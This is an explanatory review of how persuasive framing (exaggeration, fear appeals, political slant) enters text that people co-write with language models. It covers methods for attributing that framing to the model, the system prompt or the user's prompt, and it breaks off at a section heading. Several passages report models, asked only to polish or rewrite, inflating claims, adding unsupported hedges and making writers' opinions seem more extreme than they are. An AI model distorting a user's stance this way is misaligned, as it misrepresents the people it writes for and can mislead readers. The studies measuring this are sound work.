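# Attributing Persuasive Framing in Human-AI Co-Written Text to the Model or to the Prompt

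## How persuasive framing enters a co-written text

Persuasive framing is any choice of wording, emphasis or claim that pushes a reader toward a view. When a person writes a political post or a product page with the help of a language model, both shape the wording and may shape the framing. Attributing the framing means finding out whether it came from the model's own tendencies, the person's instructions, or standing instructions that the company running the tool wrote and the person usually never sees.

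*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical person who leans mildly in favour of AI in schools and drafts the post "AI might be a useful tool for personalizing the education of students." The person then clicks a button labelled "Improve my post". The new version opens with "Let's embrace the potential of AI to personalize learning" and includes the promise that AI will "revolutionize education for every student". The person finds it more engaging and publishes it. LinkedIn offered a similar button for more than two years before withdrawing it.

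The person, the company, and the model all contributed to the enthusiastic wording. The person typed none of it, but clicked "improve" and published the result. Someone at the company decided what "improve" would mean, and the model, given that instruction, wrote "revolutionize" where "help with" would have been enough.

### From training to publication

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible word (strictly, each fragment of a word) is to come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The text it starts from is the prompt.

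Developers train a language model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict large amounts of existing text, then adjust it so that human raters like its answers. Users see only the effects of this training. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, think the second stage is the most likely source of the shifts they measured, since raters may prefer answers that seem well-informed, confident or upbeat, but they did not test this explanation. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) audited the persuasive techniques in five models' everyday replies. They found that the mix of techniques varied by developer and concluded that training choices shape it.

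Framing can also enter through the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company running the tool places before every request. That company may not have trained the model. Tsirtsis and colleagues used a system prompt in their experiments that told the model to make posts clear and concise "while keeping the user's voice and meaning", which if anything discourages added framing. Another company could write a prompt that encourages it, and its users would have no way of knowing. X is unusual in having published the template behind its "Explain this post" button, which instructs the model Grok to provide "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary". Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a lean in Grok's explanations of posts about abortion to that one guideline.

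The user prompt is what the person supplies, such as an instruction, notes or a draft. Small differences in wording matter. Tsirtsis and colleagues tried three requests, asking the model to improve a post, to make it more engaging, or to write a more polished version. A prompt is neutral if it neither asks for the framing under study nor forbids it. If that framing is enthusiasm, "improve" is probably neutral, but "more engaging" is doubtful. Where the tool offers a button instead of a text box, the company writes the request as well, and the person controls only the draft.

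Chance also affects the framing. The model samples each next word at random, with more likely words chosen more often. A setting called temperature changes how often less likely words are chosen; at temperature 1, the model's own probabilities are used unchanged. The company usually fixes this setting, but nobody controls the draw, and the person sees only one of the many versions the same click could have produced. On another draw, the education post might have come back without "revolutionize". Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore generated five outputs for every combination of text and request.

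Last, the person accepts, edits or discards the text. This is the only step the person both sees and controls, but people usually change little. Röttger and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to edit an AI-written paragraph until it reflected their opinion on a political proposal. The writers changed the paragraph 23% of the time, and most of the changes were minor. Röttger and colleagues concede that people with more at stake may well read more carefully. Accepting a phrase involves the person less than thinking of it does, but the finished text doesn't show which happened.

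### Exaggeration, fear appeal and slant

Exaggeration is a claim stronger than the evidence available to the writer supports. For example, a press release might announce that a food additive causes cancer when the study found only that it might. In *Hype or not?*, Batalo, Shimomoto and Millar (2025) use a similar contrast to separate inflated claims from promotional adjectives such as "groundbreaking", which inflate a thing's value without changing the facts stated about it. They also point out that penicillin really was revolutionary. Exaggeration cannot be identified from a list of suspicious words, because it depends on what is true and what evidence the writer had.

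A fear appeal is wording that stresses danger or loss to persuade the reader, such as "Fit an alarm today, before your family is the next one on the news." In *From Emotion to Expression*, Shankaran, Lapesa and Wagner (2026) review how several disciplines treat fear in language. They distinguish the intention to evoke fear from the fear an audience feels, which is much harder to observe. The intention behind a model's output is also unclear, so in practice researchers code the wording.

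Slant is a consistent lean toward one side of a contested question, as when summaries of the gun control debate repeatedly give three paragraphs to the case for restrictions and a single clause to the case against them. One lopsided summary may be an accident of sampling, so it takes several to show a slant.

Persuasive framing is not by definition manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation is the harmful kind, which bypasses the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. On this account, manipulation wrongs the person even if it fails, because the process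 itself is disrespectful. Whether it also leads to a bad outcome is a separate question.

Fear appeals can fall on either side of that line. Akbulut and colleagues list them among eight manipulative cues, but define them narrowly, as exaggerating real dangers or fabricating new ones. Anti-smoking campaigns also frighten people, and Shankaran and colleagues note that communication researchers do not consider this manipulative if the message is careful and includes helpful information. The education post is easier to classify. It exaggerates and is more one-sided than the draft, but it would be a stretch to say it bypasses anyone's reason.

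### Four ways to measure framing

The most common method now is to give the text to an LLM judge, a second language model that looks for a list of techniques. This is cheap and can cover thousands of texts, but borderline cases are a problem. Akbulut and colleagues checked their judge against experts on clear examples of the eight cues, and it was right 94.8% of the time. Accuracy fell to 57.3% on a set chosen for difficulty, where laypeople's labels were the standard. A few experts then labelled a small sample of the hard cases. They agreed with the judge at 0.15, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and with the laypeople at slightly below 0. Akbulut and colleagues take this as evidence for the judge, but it could just as easily mean that nobody agrees on how to label the hard cases.

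A stance score places a text on a scale from "against" to "in favour". Tsirtsis and colleagues computed stance scores from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of human-written texts labelled as favourable, did the same for the unfavourable ones, and scored each new text from 0 to 1 by which average it resembled more. They combined the results from five embedding models, giving more weight to the more accurate ones. Depending on the topic, the combined score put texts on the correct side from 82% (feminism) to 93% (cloning) of the time.

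A scale between two opposing stances has no proper place for neutral text, and Tsirtsis and colleagues dropped the method for Grok's explanations because so many were neutral. Tone also affects the score. One of their human-written posts asks Hillary Clinton's campaign to stop sending emails ("I love you, but I need my space") and includes a hashtag promising the writer's vote. It scored 0.718, while a model's rewrite, which sends love and requests an "email sabbatical", scored 0.984. Both posts promise the same vote, and the rewrite differs mostly in its warmer tone.

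Another way to measure framing is through blind ratings by people. Röttger and colleagues had about ten readers rate each paragraph on 29 attributes, such as how extreme the writer's opinion seemed and how educated the writer seemed, without mentioning AI. This method comes closest to measuring how framing affects an audience. But the ratings are highly subjective, and one impression affects another. Writers who seemed more extreme also seemed more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). A model that only tidied up the sentences might therefore seem to have made the opinion more extreme.

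The fourth method checks claims against evidence. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had models write sales descriptions for data-gathering software. They compared the data fields promised in each description with the sample output the model saw while writing, and with what the software returned when the researchers ran it. Promising a field that is not in the sample output counts against the writer's honesty, while promising one that the software fails to return for most requests counts against the description's accuracy, whatever the writer knew. The first comparison matches the definition of exaggeration given above almost exactly.

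However, this method needs a record of the evidence, which most co-written texts lack, and it catches only claims specific enough to check. Tang and colleagues told their judge to ignore vague phrases such as "all product data", so it would probably also miss "Revolutionize education for every student".

### How a judge can blame the wrong model

An error that is the same everywhere does limited damage, because it cancels out when one model's score is subtracted from another's. The greater danger is an error that favours one side of the comparison, which *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) calls differential bias.

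Suppose models A and B each put a fear appeal into 20 of every 100 texts, and the judge catches 18 of the 20 for each model. The judge also wrongly flags 5% of A's other 80 texts, which are written in a plain style, and 25% of B's, which are written in an excitable one. It will therefore report 22 fear appeals for A and 38 for B. The difference comes entirely from the judge's false alarms, but a reader of the results would attribute it to B. Even if B used fear appeals half as often as A, the judge would still report about 32 for B.

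The arithmetic follows a formula in Fiedler (2026), *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*:

share flagged = true share × hit rate + (1 − true share) × false-alarm rate

One can calculate the true share from the judges' known error rates, but those rates must be measured separately for each model. Fiedler compared two models on biology questions, and the judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both made the model that was actually ahead appear, with high confidence, to be behind.

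In the audit by Poungpeth and colleagues, two experts labelled 53 AI replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques and then discussed their disagreements. Kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was .847 when all their decisions were pooled (the micro-average) and .597 when each technique counted equally, however rare (the macro-average). The experts therefore agreed well on the common techniques, and the most likely reason for the gap is that they agreed much less on some of the rare ones. If a rare technique distinguishes a model, the finding rests on labels the two experts could not agree on, and there is no firm standard for correcting a judge that is biased for or against that model's style.

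In early trials of the judges, GPT-5 mini found more techniques than the experts had, and Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer. Poungpeth and colleagues changed the instructions and chose Gemini, which under lenient scoring reached 98.1% accuracy on AI replies but 73.3% on human comments from Reddit. That gap could explain part of any difference between human and AI writing. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also one of the five models being audited.

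Other work describes biases in model judges. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) describes self-preference and family bias, in which a judge favours its own answers or those of related models, and *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) found that a text's scores change with the author's name attached to it. Both concern quality grades, and it is less clear how far they apply to labelling fear appeals. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) is more directly relevant to co-writing because it showed that typos and informal spelling led judges to find bias in neutral text. If a judge compares a person's rough draft with a model's clean rewrite, the model may seem to have removed bias that the draft never contained.

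Researchers can correct for errors in a model's labels or check the labels against another model's. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reports that analyses that used a model's labels without correction found nonexistent effects 30–38% of the time, against an intended 5%. One correction method brought the rate back down with as few as 100 human labels. Tang and colleagues, who used the same model as the judge and as one of the sellers, had another company's model reread a sample of the descriptions. The two models agreed almost completely (kappa 0.92 and 0.98 on the two platforms studied), but their task was easy because they only had to identify which of twelve data fields a short description mentioned.

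### The question in exact form

We can make "Who added the enthusiasm?" testable by asking how the text would have differed if one source had changed and the rest had stayed the same. To test the model's effect, a researcher can give another model the same draft of the education post and the same instructions, repeat this many times because sampling varies the output, and count how often words like "revolutionize" appear. To test the prompt's effect, the researcher can return to the first model and replace "improve" with "correct the spelling". Each comparison gives a difference between two averages, which is better evidence of what the tool tends to do than of what happened in any single post.

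Calling an output "different" requires saying what it is being compared with. No output exists without a model, so a model's effect is always relative to some other model. The untouched draft can also serve as a baseline, but that comparison removes the model and the instruction together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

Keeping the person's behavior the same is harder, because people edit in response to what they see. A researcher can compare the versions before anyone edits them, which isolates the tool's output, or let people react to each version afresh, which captures the difference the tool made to what they published. The two methods will often give similar results when writers leave most paragraphs untouched, but they may differ when a writer edits carefully.

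It may also be impossible to separate the model's contribution from the prompt's. A request to make a text "more engaging" might lead one model to add exclamation marks and another to add a polite question. The exclamation marks are then an interaction, an effect that appears only when that model is given that prompt, so no percentage of them can be attributed to either one alone.

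## Separating the model's effect from the prompt's by controlled comparison

Three controlled comparisons are useful for co-written text, each changing one source of framing: giving different models the same prompt, giving the same model different prompts, and comparing a model's text with what people wrote from the same material.

Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, made all three with one set of texts. They studied roughly the reverse of exaggeration: qualifications that weaken a scientific claim without support in the material the writer had, such as a remark that the results do not establish a conclusion. They took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before ChatGPT and had 12 models rewrite each one. An LLM judge labelled every sentence without seeing who had written it, and the researchers counted the unsupported qualifications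 per 100 words. The authors' own paragraphs contained 0.04. Two of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Asked to polish | Asked to make the paragraph hold up under peer review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-astra | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

On the peer-review request, the gap between the two models is 0.89. Both had the same paragraphs and the same instruction, so the gap must come from the models or their settings. GPT-6-astra ran with high reasoning effort and Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking, so the settings could explain part of it. They probably don't explain most of it, because a wide gap (0.72 against 0.11) remained in a separate experiment in which Claude used extended thinking.

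Comparing one model's outputs across requests shows how the instruction affects that model. GPT-6-astra added almost nothing when asked to polish the text and a great deal when asked to prepare it for review. Testing only the polishing request would have made the two models appear to behave alike.

The authors' paragraphs provide a baseline, which shows that 0.03 is about what people write anyway and 0.94 is far above it. This comparison works only if the people and the models had the same material. In another task, Liao and colleagues gave the models a sheet listing each paper's method and results and asked for new paragraphs. By the judge's count, the original authors' discussion paragraphs contained 0.38 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, more than those of any model except GPT-6-astra. The authors knew more about their experiments than the sheet contained, so the judge counted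 their informed doubts as unsupported.

### Tendencies that all models share

Subtracting one model's score from another's removes whatever the two have in common. If every model made political posts more enthusiastic by the same amount, swapping models would show no effect.

In the British study of opinion paragraphs, Röttger and colleagues measured readers' impressions on 20 scales from 0 to 100. Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT shifted these impressions by an average of 8.8, 8.7 and 8.6 points. The models differed in how strongly they affected particular impressions, but no two had significant effects in opposite directions. The researchers could detect the shared effect because every writer had also written a paragraph alone. If they had compared the three models only with each other, they would have found the differences of degree but missed most of the effect.

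An earlier test by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), *IssueBench*, supports the same conclusion about slant. They asked eight models, all current in November 2024, to write about 212 political issues without telling them which side to take. Each model took a consistent stance (for, against or neutral) on at least 70% of the issues, and the stances were very similar across models.

But agreement among models doesn't prove that the models are the cause, because people might respond to the same prompt in the same way. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measured the similarity of 42 models' answers to open-ended requests, on a scale where 1 is identical. Answers to the same prompt averaged 0.821, and answers to paraphrases of it averaged 0.781. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that the main comparison was with answers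 to unrelated prompts, which naturally have little in common. They found that even when answers to the same prompt expressed different ideas, 20–32% of pairs passed the original paper's threshold of 0.8. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. We don't know how much of that is peculiar to models, because nobody collected human answers to the same prompts.

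*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-matched human baseline. In 2021, 86 university students drafted essays for or against self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. The researchers gave three models the same drafts and comments. The students' revisions changed the essays' meaning slightly and in various directions, while all three models changed it more and in much the same direction. The students typically changed their use of emotional words by less than 5%, whereas the models increased positive words by 37–54%.

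The word counts are firmer evidence than the "directions," which come from embeddings reduced to two dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues found that such reductions kept only 25–41% of the variation in their own data, and this loss can make texts look more alike than they are. The students in the baseline were revising their own essays, and a stranger hired to edit them might have changed more. A human copy-editor would be a better comparison for a tool that people use as a copy-editor, though the students better show what the text would have been without the tool.

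### A worked example with two models and two prompts

In an invented example, models A and B write product pages from the same notes, with either a neutral prompt or the same prompt plus "make it punchy". A researcher counts the exaggerated claims per 100 sentences.

| | Neutral prompt | "Make it punchy" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 6 |
| Model B | 5 | 17 |

Suppose a shop used to run model A with the neutral prompt and now runs model B with the punchy one. Its exaggerated claims have risen from 2 to 17 per 100 sentences, a rise of 15. Changing only the prompt would have added 4 (from 2 to 6), and changing only the model would have added 3 (from 2 to 5). Together these make 7. The remaining 8 appear only when model B receives the punchy instruction, so they are the interaction:

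17 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 8

The prompt's share of the 15 depends on the order of subtraction. If we change the prompt first, the rate goes from 2 to 6 and then, with the new model, from 6 to 17, so the prompt gets 4 and the model gets 11. If we change the model first, the rate goes from 2 to 5 and then from 5 to 17, so the model gets 3 and the prompt gets 12. The prompt is therefore responsible for 27% or 80% of the same rise, because the whole interaction is assigned to whichever source changes last. The data give no reason to prefer either order, so the company behind model B and the person who wrote the prompt could each choose the one that assigns them the smaller share.

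The size of the interaction also depends on whether we measure it in differences or multiples. "Make it punchy" multiplies A's rate by 3, and replacing A with B under the neutral prompt multiplies the rate by 2.5. If these effects multiplied together, B's punchy rate would be 2 × 3 × 2.5 = 15, which is close to the actual 17, so there is hardly any interaction when measured in multiples. But the extra claims are probably what matters to a reader of the product pages, which is a reason to use differences.

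### Splitting the interaction

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. In the example, the prompt gets (4 + 12) / 2 = 8 and the model gets (11 + 3) / 2 = 7.

Sharma, Li and Jiao (2022), in *The Counterfactual-Shapley Value*, used a version of this rule to explain sudden changes in an advertising system, and they list its attractive properties. The shares add up to the whole change (here 8 + 7 = 15). A source that makes no difference in any combination gets no share, and two sources that always make the same difference get equal shares.

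These properties are reasonable, but anyone who reports "8 for the prompt and 7 for the model" has also made several choices:

- They have split the interaction equally. The experiment didn't show that each source produced half of it. It showed that the 8 claims needed both.
- They have chosen a starting point. Here it is model A with the neutral prompt, and a different starting model or prompt would give different shares. Sharma and colleagues face the same problem and suggest a reference that resembles the observed case as closely as possible, such as the same hour a week earlier.
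- They have decided what counts as one source. If the researcher listed the model, the system prompt and the user prompt separately, the average would run over six orders instead of two, and the model's share could change although its behaviour had not.

In the table from Liao and colleagues, going from Claude polishing to GPT-6-astra revising for review raises the rate by 0.91. Changing only the request adds 0.02, changing only the model adds nothing, and the interaction is 0.89. Neither change has a noticeable effect without the other, but the Shapley shares average this away. They are about 0.47 for the request and 0.45 for the model, which makes each contribution look moderate. The four original numbers are more informative than these two shares and take up little more room.

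Still, the Shapley average is better than testing each source separately and adding up the results. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) tested both methods on an artificial process that failed only if two steps both went wrong. The Shapley shares were 0.44 and 0.45, which add up to 0.89, close to the correct total of 0.91. Testing one step at a time gave shares that added up to more than the correct total, because undoing either step would have prevented the failure.

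### Dividing up the variation across many models and prompts

When researchers compare more than a few models and prompts, they usually report how much of the variation in the results is associated with each source. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, a standard creativity test. They ran each of 10 prompts 100 times on every model, for 12,000 answers in all. An automated system rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each answer, a measure psychologists call fluency.

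They treated each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + prompt effect + interaction + variation between runs

The decomposition gives each term's spread as a share of the total spread. For fluency, the interaction figure is calculated by subtracting the other three figures from the total.

| Source of variation | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
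| Model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Interaction of model and prompt | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Within-model variation (same model, same prompt) | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The prompt mattered nearly as much as the model for how original the ideas were, but very little for how many there were. Since the prompt's share depended on the feature measured, there is no reason to expect exaggeration, fear appeals and slant to have the same percentages as each other, or as the ideas about plastic bottles.

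The percentages also depend on which prompts and models the researchers chose. None of the 10 prompts asked for more ideas, so prompts unsurprisingly had little effect on the number of ideas. Four of the prompts were minor variations on the basic one, with changes such as typos or a different order, and their originality scores were about the same. An experiment with only those five prompts would have attributed a much smaller percentage of the variation in originality to the prompt. Most of the prompts' effect on originality came from those that pushed for it, such as one that began by telling the model it was the most creative person on the planet. The models' average scores varied three times as much under that prompt as under the basic one. One model, Grok 4.1, ranked first with it and as low as eleventh with others.

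The model's share also depends on which models are compared. The 12 ranged from Mistral Nemo, a small model that anyone can download, to Gemini 3 Pro, and a set of more similar models would probably have produced a smaller share. Haase and colleagues point out that the model's share also includes the effect of each provider's default settings.

An interaction that accounts for only 12% of the variation can still account for more than half of a rise, as the same kind of calculation shows for the invented product pages. The four rates average 7.5. The punchy prompt raises a page's rate by 4 from that average, and the neutral prompt lowers it by 4. Model B raises it by 3.5, and model A lowers it by 3.5. The interaction moves each rate up or down by 2. Variation is measured by squaring these differences, which gives 16 for the prompt, 12.25 for the model and 4 for the interaction, or 50%, 38%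 and 12% of the total. Yet the same interaction made up 8 of the 15 extra claims when the shop changed both its model and its prompt.

Haase and colleagues used a single scoring system, so their table doesn't show how much the scores vary with the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measured this variation for a safety test with three LLM judges. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the uncertainty in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Collecting more texts does not reduce this error, because every new text goes to the same judge. In Messing's test, 94% of the answers were clearly safe and the judges disagreed about the rest. Labels for exaggeration might depend even more on the judge, since people agree poorly about borderline cases of manipulation.

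### Attributing the framing of a single text

The closest available method for finding out why a particular post says "revolutionize" is resampling, which means running the same draft through the same model many times with the original instruction, then many times with a different one.

Call the share of versions that contain the framing p1 under the original instruction and p0 under the alternative. The excess fraction is

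(p1 − p0) / p1

The post about AI in schools gives an example, again with invented numbers. "Revolutionize" appears in 40 of 100 new versions when the person asks the model to make the post more engaging, and in 10 of 100 when the request is "improve this post". The excess fraction is (0.40 − 0.10) / 0.40 = 0.75, so about three quarters of the versions with the word are in excess of what the milder request would have produced.

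This means there is a 75% chance that the instruction was responsible for the word in the published post only under several assumptions. One is that everything else, including the draft, model version, system prompt and settings, was the same in both sets of runs. That is hard to arrange once a company has updated its tool.

The comparison also requires the published post to be a random draw from the model's outputs. Suppose the person instead generated five versions and would have picked one with "revolutionize" whenever there was one. The chance that at least one of the five contains the word is 92% when the prompt says "more engaging" and 41% when it says "improve". The excess fraction then falls to 56%, because the person's own taste explains more of the result.

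The last assumption is that the original instruction never removes the word from a version that would otherwise have had it. If that is false, the 75% is a minimum. At most 10 in 100 versions would have contained the word anyway, so at least 30 of the 40 contain it because of the instruction. If "more engaging" would have removed the word from some of those 10, the number is higher than 30. More sampling can't show whether the assumption holds, because that would require replaying the same random draw with a different prompt. Shah notes that it is hard to keep the randomness matched once the texts the model works from diverge.

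Excess fractions for different sources can add up to more than 100%, so they cannot serve as shares of blame. Suppose we treat the rates in the invented table as probabilities. For an exaggerated sentence on a page that model B wrote with the punchy prompt, the excess fraction is (17 − 5) / 17, or 71%, relative to the neutral prompt, and (17 − 6) / 17, or 65%, relative to model A. Both figures are correct because, for most such sentences, changing either the model or the prompt would have been enough to avoid the exaggeration.

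The researcher must also decide what counts as the same framing. If the alternative instruction yields "transform education for every student", the text is still exaggerated even though the original word is gone. Counting exaggerated claims instead of a single word catches such cases, but it requires a judge to identify them.

### What counts as a neutral prompt

A prompt's effect, like a model's, depends on what it is compared with. In the school example, either "correct the spelling" or "write a more polished version" could be defended as a neutral reference. With the first, "revolutionize" would probably never appear, making the excess fraction 100%. With the second, if the word appeared in 30 of 100 versions, the fraction would be 25%.

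To create the prompts in *IssueBench*, annotators took thousands of real users' requests for writing help, replaced the topic with a blank and deleted any words that favoured a side. A request for "a positive poem" about Donald Trump's indictment became a request for a poem about whatever issue the researchers inserted. The annotators kept the users' spelling mistakes and odd phrasing. This yielded 3,916 templates, each of which the researchers could combine with a neutral, positive or negative description of an issue. The method removes explicit instructions to take sides, and the large number of templates prevents any single phrasing from deciding the result. The requested format can still affect the framing, because a rap and an academic essay on the same issue will differ in tone even if neither request mentions a stance.

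Wording that seems neutral can have large effects. Liao and colleagues tested two requests that mention neither reviewers nor caution. GPT-6-astra produced 0.61 unsupported qualifications per 100 words when asked for a scientifically accurate revision, and 0.39 when asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warrants. The peer-review request produced 0.77 in the same round of tests. When asked only to polish, the model produced about as many as the human originals contained. Most people would call a request for accuracy neutral. A researcher who used it as the reference would conclude that GPT-6-astra has a strong tendency to hedge and that mentioning peer review adds little. If the researcher used polishing as the reference instead, the model would show no such tendency, and the mention of review would seem to cause nearly all the hedging.

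A prompt can also encourage a framing without mentioning it. Tang and colleagues call a prompt neutral even though it told models to get their product selected more often, and they attribute the resulting sales tactics to the models. The differences between models support this attribution, since all of them had the same prompt. But the tactics the models shared might be due as much to the goal in the prompt as to the models.

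No prompt is neutral in general, so it is better to name the reference prompt than to call it neutral. Others can check a claim such as "adds 12 exaggerated claims per 100 sentences compared with the instruction to write a product page from these notes." It also helps to use several reference prompts and report the range. Messing requires such variants to keep the same task and answer format, because otherwise the researcher is averaging over different tasks. By that standard, "correct the spelling" and "write a more polished version" do not belong in the same set.

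### How many samples it takes

Chance can easily outweigh the differences in these examples. Suppose models A and B each write one page of 20 sentences with the neutral prompt, at their invented rates of 2 and 5 exaggerated claims per 100 sentences. If each sentence is an independent draw, B's page will contain more exaggerated claims than A's only about half the time. The pages will tie about a third of the time, and A's will contain more roughly one time in seven. A side-by-side screenshot of two outputs is therefore very weak evidence about the models, even though B exaggerates two and a half times as often.

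To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard, a researcher would need nearly 600 sentences, or about 30 pages, from each model. The real number is probably higher because sentences on the same page tend to resemble each other. Resampling a single text also requires a large sample. If "revolutionize" appears in 40 of 100 versions with one instruction and 30 of 100 with another, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true difference could be zero.

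Using one output per prompt also exaggerates the prompt's effect. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reworded test questions without changing their meaning and found that the rewording accounted for up to half of the variation in a model's performance. They acknowledge that, because they ran each version only once, some of that variation is chance and the figure is an upper limit.

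Whether to repeat runs or add new texts depends on whether the claim is about a set of texts or a single one. Liao and colleagues generated only one version of each paragraph per request, but chance largely averages out over their 77 paragraphs. When they repeated the peer-review request, GPT-6-astra's rate went from 0.72 to 0.77 and GPT-5.5's from 0.25 to 0.20. Changes of that size are too small to explain a gap of 0.89, but they are larger than the 0.02 difference between Claude's two requests, which amounts to about two sentences in the whole set. For a claim about one paragraph, the researcher has to run that paragraph again, because single versions of the other 76 are little help. Haase and colleagues found that average originality stabilized after relatively few runs, but that it took at least 50 to see the full range of what a model might produce, including rare extreme answers.

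## What models add when asked only to edit or expand political text

In the British study of opinion paragraphs, Röttger and colleagues gave each writer three of 100 political propositions, such as making COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each one, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons as bullet points, and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. The researchers then gave the rating, the bullet points or the paragraph to Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT, and the writer edited the resulting paragraph.

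Models given a rating or bullet points had to write a short paragraph, and models given a full paragraph had to "improve" or "rewrite" it without changing its length. None of these requests called for a stronger opinion or a different emotional tone.

About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs. The models' help changed the readers' average impressions by these amounts, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Impression | Change with AI |
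|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in political opinion | +4.5 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Fearful | −0.7 |
| Open to changing their view | −0.8 |
| Disgusted | −3.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

The figures include the writers' own edits. They leave out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph and would presumably have published it, but including those cases made little difference. With 2.9 million ratings, even the 0.7 change in fear is statistically significant, so the sizes of these changes are more informative than their significance.

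Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of the writers with what the writers had reported about themselves, and found that the AI paragraphs made those impressions less accurate. Yet the writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. Most writers also said they did not want AI to make their opinions seem more extreme.

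The models raised perceived confidence by 7.8 points on average, but they changed some writers' paragraphs much more than others. Paragraphs originally at the 10th percentile for confidence gained 18.3 points, while those at the 90th gained 2.6. Part of this gap is probably regression to the mean, because a paragraph that scores low partly by chance will tend to score higher on a second measurement. But the standard deviation of the confidence ratings also fell from 24.1 to 20.5, which regression to the mean would not cause.

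These changes may also affect what readers believe. In a later experiment, 7,996 new readers gave their views before and after reading some of the paragraphs. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further than the human ones. This advantage was 2.9 points where the model had most changed readers' impressions of the writer, and undetectable where it had changed them least. Röttger and colleagues infer that this distortion itself makes the text more persuasive. But models change weak paragraphs the most, so the human paragraphs in the high-distortion group were probably weaker to begin with, which could explain some of the advantage.

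### The less the writer supplies, the more the model adds

The size of the shift depended heavily on what the model received:

| Input | Request | Average shift across 20 impressions |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 0 to 100 | Write a paragraph | 10.5 |
| Bullet points | Write a paragraph | 10.2 |
| Full paragraph | Improve it | 6.0 |
| Full paragraph | Rewrite it | 4.8 |

In this experiment, the person's input mattered far more than the choice of model. The three models' averages differed by only 0.2 points, while asking for an improvement instead of a rewrite made a difference of 1.2 points, and supplying a paragraph instead of a rating made one of about 5.

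This doesn't mean that the person asked for the framing. A writer who supplies only a rating of 80 has given no reasons, examples or tone, so the model has to provide all of them. Bullet points supply the reasons, yet they reduced the average shift by only 0.3. The shift seems to shrink mainly when the model has the person's own sentences to work from. Even then, a shift of about 5 points remained. The writer had already supplied a complete paragraph, so it is hard to attribute that shift to anything but the model and the request to rewrite.

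The averages combine welcome changes, such as greater clarity, with unwelcome ones, so they don't show how much more extreme the writers seemed with each kind of input. Röttger and colleagues report that this increase was largest with bullet points.

### Attempts to preserve the writer's stance

Writers may accept the shifts because they don't know about them, so Röttger and colleagues tested whether warnings would help. Of 669 new writers, some saw a pop-up warning before editing the AI paragraph and again before choosing between it and their own. One of the warnings said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. None of the warnings reliably changed how often writers edited the AI paragraph (23% of the time without a warning) or how often they preferred it to their own (58%). Each warning group had only 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a small effect.

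The researchers then tried to change the model's output. In a study of 769 writers, all of whose paragraphs the models wrote from bullet points, they compared three versions of the tool:

| Version | Increase in perceived extremity | Writers who preferred the AI text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 7.4 | 58.9% |
| Added instruction to preserve the writer's stance | 6.2 | not compared here |
| Reranking | 3.4 | 48.8% |

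The added 113-word instruction described the polarizing effect, mentioned that most writers disliked it, and told the model not to distort the writer's stance. The reduction from 7.4 to 6.2 was not statistically significant (p = .08), so the instruction may have helped a little or not at all.

Reranking worked better, cutting the polarizing effect by more than half. The researchers trained one program to predict how extreme an AI paragraph would seem to readers, and another to predict from the bullet points how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The model wrote several candidates, and the tool chose the one whose predicted extremity was closest to the writer's, penalizing overshooting more than undershooting.

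The models could write less extreme paragraphs from the same notes, but did not usually do so by default. Writers liked the reranked paragraphs less. Reranking also removed about a quarter of the gains in confidence and clarity, probably because readers who find a writer extreme also tend to find them confident and clear. A company that wants people to use its tool therefore has some reason to leave the exaggerated stance in.

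### A push toward one side

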